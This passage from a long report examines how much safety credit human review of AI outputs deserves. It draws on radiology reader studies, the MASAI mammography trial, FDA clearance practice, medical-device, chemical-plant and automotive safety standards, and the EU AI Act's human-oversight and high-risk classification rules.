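On the same assumption, the program alone would have made about a third fewer errors than the readers it assisted. This comparison is rough, because a case with several images gives the program more chances both to raise a false alarm and to find a real fracture. But readers missed 421 fractures with the program's help, and the program's own misses could account for only about 170 of them. In most of the others, the program had probably marked the fracture and the reader answered that there was none.

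Imagen had every reader's answer to every case, so it could have calculated the catch rate just by sorting the answers by whether the program had been right. The estimate would have been imprecise, since the program was probably wrong in only about 18 of the 200 cases, but it would have ruled out some of the possibilities in the table.

There is a good argument that regulators do not need the catch rate for a program used under the conditions of the test. Patients care about the final diagnosis, and a reader study counts the program's errors at roughly the rate they occur. If the program is seldom wrong, even a poor catch rate does little harm. The argument does not extend to other conditions, because the result then depends on how readers respond when errors become more common.

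### Experiments that isolate the AI's errors

Dratsch and colleagues measured that response directly in the mammogram experiment. After wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists still gave correct ratings about 20% of the time, and very experienced ones 46%. These figures are in effect catch rates. They may be lower than in ordinary practice, because the correct suggestions at the start had built up the readers' trust.

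*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on magnetic resonance images of 200 knees, with and without AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it, but the researchers attributed 45.5% of the mistakes they still made to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of experience.

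Errors fell from 12.8% to 3.6% of diagnoses with the software, and a regulator could rightly conclude from that alone that it helped. But in nearly half of the remaining errors, the AI had misled the clinician, so further progress would depend heavily on a better AI or better review. The improvement came mostly from clinicians accepting correct advice and is weak evidence of how well they resisted bad advice.

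### Software that works without a reader

The FDA applies a different test when no specialist reads the image. In April 2018, a month before the OsteoDetect decision, it authorized IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends rescreening in 12 months.

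Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the decisive trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They had set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity before the trial. Among the 819 participants they could analyze, the software reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

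OsteoDetect had no comparable target. Imagen tested the program alone to characterize its accuracy, and the FDA's special controls use such results mainly for labelling. When a reader uses the program, the maker has to show that the reader does better with it than without it, instead of meeting a fixed standard. The difficulty of showing this depends on the reader. A program of modest accuracy may help a family doctor who seldom looks at wrist X-rays but add nothing for a hand surgeon.

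Even with autonomous software such as IDx-DR, an eye specialist examines the patients it refers and can correct its false alarms. But a patient whose disease it misses may not be tested again for a year. Its makers therefore had to show that it had high sensitivity without a reviewer, whereas the makers of assistive software can rely partly on the clinician to find what the software misses.

### Mammography aids in routine use

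Mammography has the longest record of such software in clinical use. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. Early systems marked suspicious areas for the radiologist to examine, and the FDA approved them based on their performance in premarket studies.

Computer-aided detection had disappointing results in practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 US facilities, seven of which began using the technology between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the change was not statistically significant.

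A later study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015), found no benefit from the software in the mammograms of about 324,000 women, which 271 radiologists read from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Radiologists who worked both with and without the software found a smaller share of the cancers when they used it.

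Neither study randomly assigned the software, so differences between facilities or patients could have affected the results. The software was also much weaker than current AI. But both studies covered radiologists at work, reading their usual caseloads, with real consequences for patients, which no reader study does.

One reason for the gap is that reader studies contain far more disease than routine screening. The reader study of Transpara, a newer AI program for mammograms, used 240 cases, made up of 100 cancers, 40 false alarms from earlier screening and 100 normal exams, according to Innolitics. In ordinary screening, perhaps five women in 1,000 have cancer.

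A hypothetical program might flag 90% of cancers and 10% of exams without cancer. In a set of 240 cases like Transpara's, it would flag 90 cancers and 14 other exams, so 87% of its flags would be correct. Among 1,000 women in routine screening, it would flag four or five cancers and about 100 other exams, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. A radiologist can do well in the laboratory by following the flags, but following them in the clinic leads to many unnecessary tests. A radiologist who learns to dismiss flags may also dismiss the few that mark cancers.

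A higher proportion of diseased cases also makes readers look harder. Readers in a laboratory know they are being tested, expect to find abnormalities and can take their time. In a long session of almost entirely normal mammograms, readers could well notice a smaller share of the cancers that the software misses.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for newer software comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the full results. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in European screening. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with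 the highest scores. On higher-risk exams, radiologists also had the software's marks to guide them.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, and the AI group did not have more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the interim results, radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the AI group.

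This trial is much stronger evidence than a reader study because the radiologists were screening real patients, and the researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening and followed them long enough to find cancers that screening had missed. The earlier disappointing results are therefore a poor guide to what current software can do, at least in a well-run screening program that uses it in this way.

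The trial still does not show how often radiologists catch the AI's errors, because different catch rates can produce the same sensitivity. Suppose that 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer and screening found 805 of them, a sensitivity of 80.5%. Suppose also that radiologists followed every flag. The software might have flagged 780 cancers, with radiologists finding 25 of the 220 it missed, a catch rate of 11%. Or it might have flagged 700, with radiologists finding 105 of the 300 it missed, a catch rate of 35%.

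The benefit is even harder to attribute to human review because the AI group did better with fewer human readings. Some of the gain probably came from directing radiologists' attention to the exams where they were most likely to find cancer. This is a good reason to use the software, but a screening program that wanted to cut the remaining human readings would need to know how many cancers those readings catch that the software misses.

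### Updates and monitoring after clearance

The evidence on readers can also become out of date. Transpara received its FDA clearance on 21 November 2018. According to Innolitics, radiologists' average AUC in the supporting reader study rose from 0.866 to 0.886, a modest but statistically significant gain. Innolitics also reports that the maker relied on its reader study of version 1.3.0 when it sought clearance for version 1.5.0, and that for a clearance in 2022 it tested the software alone on 10,690 exams and compared it with the predicate, version 1.7.0.

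Testing the software alone is a sensible way to check that an update has not made it less accurate. The large number of exams makes the test precise, and repeating a reader study for every version would be slow and expensive. But readers may respond differently to a new version, particularly if it makes fewer errors and they come to trust it more, and a test without readers cannot detect this change.

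The special controls also do not require makers to measure how readers perform after a device goes on sale. When the FDA reclassified medical image analyzers in 2020, one commenter asked it to require data from clinical use where necessary, periodic retraining of clinicians and a quality assurance process for each device. The agency refused all three, replying that it had nearly 20 years of experience with these devices, had never required postmarket studies of them and had seen no signals that such studies were needed. It had received no reports of problems with the devices in the previous ten years. It kept its general power to order postmarket surveillance of a class II device under certain conditions.

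The absence of reports is weak evidence that readers were catching the software's errors. If a program fails to mark a cancer and the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may never learn of the mistake, or may attribute it to the radiologist. The mammography study by Lehman and colleagues, published within that ten-year period, compared large numbers of patients and found a problem that individual reports could hardly have revealed.

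In 2026 the FDA rejected the argument that radiologists can easily tell when image-reading software goes wrong. Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, had petitioned the agency to let companies market further devices of four types without a new 510(k) if they already held a suitable clearance. The companies would have had to monitor the devices after sale and provide training. One factor the FDA considers for such exemptions is whether users can readily detect changes that affect safety before they cause harm. The petition argued that licensed radiologists could detect such changes by looking at the images or through routine testing.

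The agency disagreed in its letter of 1 April. Carey reports that it pointed out that the software's output may lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows the patient's true condition. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The agency also argued that exemption would not be in the public interest (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

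The letter also gave a practical reason to keep premarket review. Over several years, the FDA had put every 510(k) application for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants had already had similar software cleared. If experienced makers so often submit inadequate tests, leaving the remaining safeguards to the reader would be risky.

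Most public comments opposed the petition. In its comments, the American College of Radiology called for clear requirements for a "qualified end user", to ensure that clinicians can help reduce the risk to patients. Such requirements could keep untrained users away from a device, but they would not show how many errors a qualified user catches.

Newer products will make that question more pressing because they draft the report as well as mark the image. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted breakthrough designation to First Read, which analyzes chest X-rays and drafts text for the radiology report (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Harrison.ai has announced the same designation for its report-drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based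 Draft Radiology Reporting*, 2026). The designation gives a maker closer contact with the agency and faster review, but it does not authorize sale.

Reviewing an AI-drafted radiology report is a different task from comparing an X-ray with a box drawn around a fracture. The draft may be fluent and almost entirely correct, and if it omits a tumour, no sentence in it will look wrong. The primary care physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Radiologists may catch a larger share, since they have the image in front of them, but a study that compares only the accuracy of final reports would not show whether they do.

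## Safety standards that count a person as a protective measure: medical devices, chemical plants and cars

Reader studies test people and software together, but engineers who assess the safety of a whole product or plant more often do it on paper. They list what could go wrong, then count the measures that could prevent each fault from causing harm. A person can be one of those measures. Medical device standards let makers count a clinician without estimating how often the clinician succeeds. Standards for chemical plants and cars do use numbers, and both have a benchmark of nine successes in ten.

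Plant operators and drivers respond to something that has already begun, so they are not strictly reviewers, who approve an output before it takes effect. But their industries have had to decide how far to trust a person as a safeguard, and chemical engineers in particular have written down what a person needs to be reliable in that role.

### Medical devices: credit without a number

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks three ways to control a risk. The preferred option is an inherently safe design, in which the hazardous situation cannot occur. One example in BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* is electrical equipment whose live parts nobody can touch. If that is impossible, the maker adds protective measures, which make harm less likely or less severe. Safety information, such as warnings and instructions, comes last.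 MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* lists all three as controls.

Human review can count as a protective measure or as safety information. If a program cannot send a prescription until a pharmacist confirms it, the confirmation step is a protective measure. If the manual only tells the pharmacist to check each prescription, that instruction is safety information. Either way, the patient depends on the pharmacist noticing the error, because a pharmacist can click to confirm a prescription without checking it.

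ISO 14971 requires device makers to verify that their risk controls are effective, but it sets no minimum share of errors that a human reviewer must catch. The companion guidance from ISO (2020) has a section on risks whose probability cannot be estimated. The risk that a clinician misses a wrong output will often be one of them, unless the maker has measured how often this happens.

A related standard, IEC 62304, covers how companies develop and maintain medical device software. It has three safety classes: A if no injury is possible, B if a non-serious injury is possible, and C if serious injury or death is possible (Electronic Design, *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*). The class determines how much of the standard's development process the maker has to follow. Makers set it after considering risk controls outside the software, according to MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software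 Lifecycle*, so a separate hardware safety mechanism can lower the class. A health care procedure can also lower it, because the amended standard recognizes such procedures as external controls.

Suppose a program looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. A missed bleed can kill, which points to class C. If a radiologist also reads every scan, the maker can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the program belongs in a lower class. The maker may then develop the software less rigorously, which could leave the radiologist with more errors to catch.

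Much of this way of classifying software comes from IEC's *Amendment 1* of 2015, which added a risk-based approach to the original 2006 text. According to Johner Institute, an attempt at a second edition ended around the start of 2022, and the amended text stayed in force.

The FDA puts the steps in the opposite order, so makers have to assess risk before they account for any control measures. Its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes two levels of documentation for software that needs the agency's review. A maker should provide Enhanced documentation if, without those measures, a failure or flaw in the software could create a situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, and Basic documentation otherwise. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues a Draft Guidance for Content of Premarket Submissions* points out that the agency's 2005 guidance also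 had makers assess risk before control measures.

Commenting on the 2021 draft, StarFish Medical warned that the same software could face different documentation demands under the FDA's guidance and IEC 62304. In the brain-scan example, the radiologist's review might lower the IEC class but should not change the FDA level. The difference matters because under the draft only the Enhanced level called for full protocols and reports from tests of the software's individual units and of how they work together.

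The radiologist's reading can still count in the risk assessment that the FDA requires at both levels, in which the maker must show that it has appropriately mitigated the risks. The guidance also asks makers to consider risks in the context of the device's intended use, so a maker has some room to argue that the radiologist is part of that use and not an added control. The FDA's order of steps is still safer, because if the maker has overestimated the radiologist, the agency at least has detailed evidence about the software.

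The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, built the clinician's role into a 2014 framework for ranking software. It has four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV:

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
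| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "drives" management if clinicians use its output to guide their next steps, for example to decide which patients to see first. It "informs" management if the output adds to what they know but will not trigger action in the near term. For critically ill patients, software that informs is placed two categories lower than software that diagnoses. The maker gets this reduction by stating the information's intended use. In the experiments described earlier, many clinicians adopted suggestions they were free to reject, so software intended only to inform may often drive management in practice.

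The EU gives less weight to the distinction. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, software belongs at least in class IIa if it provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and to III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The rule assumes that a person makes the decision and sets the class by what could happen if the decision is wrong. Its wording does not provide a lower class for software whose maker says users will review its output carefully.

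### Chemical plants: usually a tenfold reduction at most

In layer of protection analysis, chemical engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would begin, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard, or layer, fails when needed. They assign such a probability to the operator too. IEC 61511, the safety standard for instrumented systems in the process industry, describes the method in an informative (non-mandatory) annex, which the second edition kept (IEC, 2016). *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft from 2000 with a worked example.

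In the example, a reactor loses its cooling water. Pressure rises and could burst a plastic column, releasing flammable vapour that might catch fire and injure someone. The plant had lost cooling water once in 15 years, and the team cautiously assumed once in 10. It then counted five layers:

| Layer | Probability that it fails | Expected frequency of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Once in 10 years |
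| Controls on electrical equipment prevent ignition | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| Control system shuts off the steam | 0.1 | Once in 1,000 years |
| Operator responds to an alarm and shuts off the steam | 0.1 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Restricted access keeps people away | 0.1 | Once in 100,000 years |
| Relief valve releases the pressure | 0.01 | Once in 10 million years |

The team credited the operator with reducing risk by a factor of 10, the same as the automatic control system. Its stated reason was that an operator is always present in the control room. Someone must be there to respond, but their presence is weak evidence that the response will be right nine times out of ten.

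The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. When the team considered a second cause of high pressure, a failure of the steam control loop, it stopped counting the control system as a layer. It still counted the operator, because the alarm ran on a different controller.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives the same figure for operators, saying that their probability of failing to take the correct action is typically assumed to be 0.1 in a well-designed system. A probability of 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring. But HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats any alarm credited with more than a tenfold risk reduction as a safety instrumented system, so a company that claims more than that normally has to engineer the alarm and the operator's response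 to stricter standards.

One reason for the limit is that an operator can fail at any of several steps. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, lists four: detecting the alarm, diagnosing its cause, working out a response, and carrying it out correctly and in time. If the steps were independent and equally reliable, each would have to succeed 97.4% of the time for the operator to succeed 90% of the time. To reduce risk by a factor of 100, the operator would have to succeed 99% of the time, which would require each step to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

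Lack of time or practice also limits the credit. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) cites an older estimate for nuclear control rooms that operators with at least 10 minutes have a 90% chance of diagnosing the problem correctly, and those with 40 minutes have a 99% chance. The paper also offers a way to calculate an operator's failure rate, starting from 0.0008 for a task performed several times a day. In one example, ordinary fatigue and poor communication rules multiply that rate by 6, and practising only twice a year multiplies it by another 16.5. The result is about 0.08, close to the standard 0.1.

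The draft annex gives much less credit to people under stress. It lists a failure probability of 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress, and of 0.5 to 1 for a person who is. At 0.5 the operator reduces the risk by a factor of 2, and at 1 the operator does not reduce it at all.

Bridges and HSE set out what a plant needs before it can count an operator:

- The alarm must be independent of the fault and of the other layers. An operator whose mistake started the event cannot count as the safeguard against it, because the tiredness or distraction behind the mistake may still be there.
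- The operator needs enough time to notice the alarm, decide what to do and finish doing it before the accident becomes unavoidable. Bridges allows five minutes for the decision in a simple process and ten in a complex one.
- There must be a written procedure. For safety-related alarms, HSE cites an industry guide, EEMUA 191, which calls for a response that is "simple, obvious and invariant".
- Operators need training, with enough practice to respond without looking anything up.
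- The company must test the response and audit the tests. Bridges prefers drills to expert judgment.

EEMUA 191 also expects companies to state and verify the operator workload they assume. In 1994, a lightning strike upset the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales, and two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Most of the plant's 2,040 alarms had high priority, including many that were only informative. The operators missed liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled. HSE's investigators recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on someone responding to a control system alarm.

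Companies do not always meet these conditions before they take the credit. Bridges reports that some believe a procedure and a training program are enough to claim the factor of 10. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, write from experience at Dow Chemical that safety teams often struggle to judge how much credit to give operators. HSE (2016) warned in a slide presentation that an operator no longer counts as an independent layer if the alarm depends on the control system's own sensor, or if the operator has other demands on their time.

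Proper testing would take only about an hour per operator per year at the plant Bridges considers, which has 20 operators and 130 critical alarms. That makes 2,600 combinations of operator and alarm. If the responses are similar enough to form one group, the plant can test a random sample of 131 combinations. If eight or more fail, the plant loses the credit for the whole group. By a binomial calculation, a plant whose operators really failed 10% of the time would pass only about 4% of the time. Because a real emergency is more stressful than a drill, Bridges suggests assuming twice the error rate, and four failures would then be enough to lose the credit.

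At three chemical sites, supervisors handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed their response. The operators passed every drill. This is good evidence that they knew what to do and could do it quickly, but no evidence that they would have noticed the alarm, because they learned of it from the card.

### Cars: the share of drivers who can avoid harm

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, credits the driver's ability to avoid harm. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be (S0 to S3), how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation (E0 to E4) and controllability, which is how well the people involved could avoid the harm (C0 to C3). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the assumed driver as average, in suitable condition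 and with standard training.

The ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system. The levels run from A to D, the strictest. The table shows the effect of the driver when the harm could be fatal and the situation is common (S3 and E4):

| Class | Description | Share of drivers or others who can usually avoid harm | Required level |
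|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

The two percentages correspond to failure rates of one in 100 and one in ten, the same figures that HSE gives for its best and typical operators. Chemical engineers multiply the operator's failure rate by those of the other layers to estimate how often an accident will happen, whereas car engineers use the controllability class to decide how much effort to put into the electronics. IEC 62304 is similar to the car standard in this respect, since a radiologist's review can lower the software's class.

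The shares are less exact than they look. Electronic Design points out that the definition of C2 does not specify which drivers the 90% refers to, or whether "usually" means more than half the time or more than 90% of the time. The figures are also guidance rather than requirements, so manufacturers have considerable discretion.

If 20 drivers out of 20 avoid a crash in a simulator, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that at least 86% of similar drivers would. To support a claim of 90% with the same confidence, 29 drivers would all have to succeed, and a claim of 99% would take 299. A C1 rating earns the manufacturer the lower safety level, but proving it by experiment would take hundreds of drivers.

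The credit for human control shrinks when the car drives itself. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* concludes that controllability will generally become C3 from automation level 3 upwards, which means engineers have to design the electronics as if nobody will step in to prevent harm. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and a person takes over on request. At levels 4 and 5, the car does not need a person to take over, and the person in it may be unable to control it, for example because they are blind or never learned to drive.

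*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes crediting the vehicle's own fallback system instead of the driver. For example, a self-driving truck with a fault might pull onto the shoulder and stop. Anyone claiming this credit would have to state the driving conditions, the type of fault, the time limit, what counts as failure and the number of tests. The credit would depend on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so a few lucky tests would not be enough. Shinde and colleagues would also compare the designed capability with the capability that tests support, since a truck cannot pull over if the shoulder is blocked.

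This is a much higher standard of evidence than ISO 26262 applies to human drivers, whom engineers can assign to a class largely by judgment. The proposal's logic also applies to people. A hospital that relies on a pharmacist to catch wrong prescriptions could state which errors the pharmacist catches, under what workload, how many tests support that claim and how uncertain the result is.

### What an AI reviewer would need for the same credit

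Suppose a hazard would cause harm once in 10 years without a human safeguard. An operator with full credit fails one time in ten, which reduces the harm to once in 100 years. Now suppose the hazard is a dangerously wrong AI output, which also occurs once in 10 years, and a reviewer checks every output. If the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the dangerously wrong outputs and never overrides a correct one, the risk reduction factor is 1 ÷ (1 − *c*), so a factor of 10 requires a catch rate of 90%.

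The catch rates in the experiments described earlier are far lower. The table applies them to the same hazard and generously leaves out false overrides:

| Safeguard | Dangerous events stopped | Harm falls from once in 10 years to |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with full credit | 90% | Once in 100 years |
| Physicians in the Pakistani trial | About 62% | Once in 26 years |
| Clinicians judging short fictional cases | At most 50% | At best once in 20 years |
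| Very experienced radiologists reading mammograms | 46% | Once in 18 years |
| Physicians checking CORA's answers and sources | 34% | Once in 15 years |
| Physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients | About 33% | Once in 15 years |
| Operator under stress, by the draft annex | 0% to 50% | Once in 10 to 20 years |

Most of these reviewers would get about as much credit as the draft annex gives an operator under stress, even though they were reviewing written cases or images with no emergency in progress. The comparison is rough because the operator's 90% is a planning figure, while the reviewers' rates come from experiments in which errors were far more common than once in 10 years.

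The two jobs also differ in how often the person must make a judgment. In the example, the operator deals with one alarm in 10 years. If the AI system produces 100 outputs a day, the reviewer must examine 365,000 over the same period to find the one that is dangerous. If the reviewer wrongly changed 0.1% of the others, there would be about 365 false overrides for one chance to prevent the harm.

Layer of protection analysis can largely ignore needless interventions by operators, because shutting down a reactor for no reason costs the company money but usually leaves the plant in a safe state. Many AI decisions have no safe state, because rejecting a correct diagnosis or a sound loan application harms the patient or applicant.

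### Does the comparison with an alarm hold?

Operators and reviewers of AI decisions are alike in some ways. Both need time, training, a manageable workload and the authority to act, and both become less reliable when the system alerts them too often. A pharmacist who has to dismiss hundreds of pointless warnings is in much the same position as the operators at Milford Haven.

But an alarm's purpose, as defined in *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, is to notify the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a response. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, it should direct the operator's attention, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A wrong AI output usually arrives in the same format and with the same confident wording as a correct one, so the reviewer has to discover the problem without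 such a signal before any procedure for dealing with it can help.

The chemical industry's rules suggest that human review of AI decisions deserves little credit. Bridges excludes any response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault, however well trained the operator is. Much AI review is closer to that excluded task than to a practised response, because the reviewer does not know in advance what kind of error to look for. The drills that best support crediting operators with a factor of 10 in risk reduction also did not test whether operators could detect a problem, which is the hardest step for an AI reviewer.

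Driving is a closer comparison, since cars can also fail without an alarm. In an analysis of automated lane centering, the US road safety agency NHTSA lists loss of the system without warning to the driver as one of five hazards. Another is a poor handover, in which the driver has too little time or is confused about who is steering. Still, a driver watching the road can see the car drift out of its lane. A clinician reading a plausible but wrong recommendation may have nothing comparable to look at, particularly if the record lacks the fact that would expose the error.

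An AI system can be made to raise something like an alarm, for instance by flagging outputs it is uncertain about. This could help reviewers concentrate on the right cases, but it would not meet the independence condition, because the same model produces both the error and the warning, and the model will not flag errors it is confident about. HSE's objection to an alarm that depends on the control system's own sensor also applies here.

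A simple program, separate from the AI, could compare every AI-recommended prescription with the patient's allergy record and alert the pharmacist to a conflict. This would be closer to a chemical plant alarm, because the pharmacist would have a clear signal and a defined response, and the hospital could run similar drills. A tenfold credit might well be reasonable for that one type of error if the drills also covered whether pharmacists noticed the alert. The credit would not extend to a wrong dose or a wrong diagnosis, because the pharmacist would still have no alarm for those errors.

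Reviewers have one advantage over plant operators in that they perform their task every day, while an operator may go years without a particular alarm. Bridges's calculation shows how strongly practice affects reliability. But reviewers mostly practise approving correct outputs, often without learning which errors they missed.

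## The EU AI Act: review is required but does not lower the risk class

Under the car standard, a manufacturer can assign the electronics a lower safety level if the driver can usually avoid a crash. The EU's AI Act does not allow the equivalent for AI. A company that sells hiring software cannot take it out of the high-risk class by requiring a recruiter to check every recommendation. The company must make human oversight possible in any case, and may then count that oversight when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Human review therefore has almost no effect on the system's risk class, but it can help a good deal when the company shows that the system complies.

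### Why a reviewer does not change the class

Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration.

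The main duties for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier, moved them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)). The European Parliament gave the late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

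In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission bases the risk class on a system's purpose for all Annex III uses. A program that grades exams, for example, is meant to evaluate students whether or not a teacher approves each grade.

The practical advantage of this reading is that providers can't lower a system's class by promising review that their customers might never do. The provider classifies the system before selling it, but the deployer hires the reviewers and sets their workload. The disadvantage is that effective review doesn't lower the class either, so a provider has the same duties whether its customers catch nearly every error or none.

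The antibiotic software described earlier can fall outside US medical device rules, but in the EU it would be in class IIa or higher. Those classes require an outside assessment, so if the software used AI, it would normally also be high-risk under the AI Act.

The Omnibus narrowed the product route slightly. AI that only assists users or optimizes performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component, as long as its failure would not endanger anyone. Under the new wording, providers get no credit for the chance that a user might notice the failure in time.

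### The four exceptions

An Annex III system can still leave the high-risk class by meeting any one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The European Commission reads them narrowly, and gives examples of what qualifies and what does not:

| Exception | Example that qualifies | What rules a system out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking data, or labelling it "useful" or "less useful" |
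| Improving the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Compares completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the case |

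A provider can use how people work with the system to help show that one of these exceptions applies, but only as evidence of what the system does. The second and third exceptions, for example, require a person to finish the assessment before the software processes it, so the software checks the person's work, which is the reverse of human review.

The third exception is the only one that depends on human review of the AI's output. If a program reports that an officer's refusal of a benefit departs from earlier decisions, the office may change the refusal only after "proper" review. The Commission expects the reviewer to consider the evidence behind the original decision together with the program's result. It also expects the program to give information about the discrepancy, not just flag it.

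A reviewer who follows these instructions has a better chance of rejecting a bad flag than one who sees only an alert. The exception is also fairly safe when the program misses something, because the officer's decision stands. But the Commission does not ask how many bad flags reviewers reject. If they accept almost all of them, the program is in practice changing the officers' decisions, and the provider could learn this only by checking the results.

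What counts as a preparatory task matters more for everyday AI tools. Giving an official general background information can count, but giving a specific recommendation or evaluation cannot, because the Commission considers that it plays a decisive role in the decision even if the official is free to reject it. A program could therefore qualify if it shows a benefits officer the residence rules, but not if it marks an applicant as failing them.

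The medical experiments described earlier support that distinction. Physicians who started with the right answer often gave it up after seeing a wrong recommendation, so a reviewer's freedom to reject advice is weak evidence that the advice has little influence. General information can also mislead, for instance if a search tool leaves out the one provision that favours the applicant. The Commission partly deals with this in its visa-processing example of a procedural task, which excludes tools that filter out or hide documents.

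Two further rules limit the exceptions. A system that profiles people, by using their personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work, is always high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a program that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. It loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which counts as profiling. A provider also cannot gain an exception by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses the parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

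The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. If the system meets one of the conditions, there is no separate test of whether it poses a significant risk, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain.

The guidelines appear to still be a draft as of early December 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The summary of the November meeting of national representatives in the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not mention a final version. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

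### What providers and deployers must do about oversight

Article 14 contains the rule on human oversight. The Omnibus left its wording alone, according to a copy of *Article 14* checked against the official text. Its first four paragraphs work as follows:

1. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. The aim of oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.
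3. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds them into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out.
4. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

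Oversight in this sense is broader than human review. None of the first four paragraphs requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect, so monitoring the system and being able to stop it may be enough for some uses. The fifth paragraph, however, requires two people to confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it.

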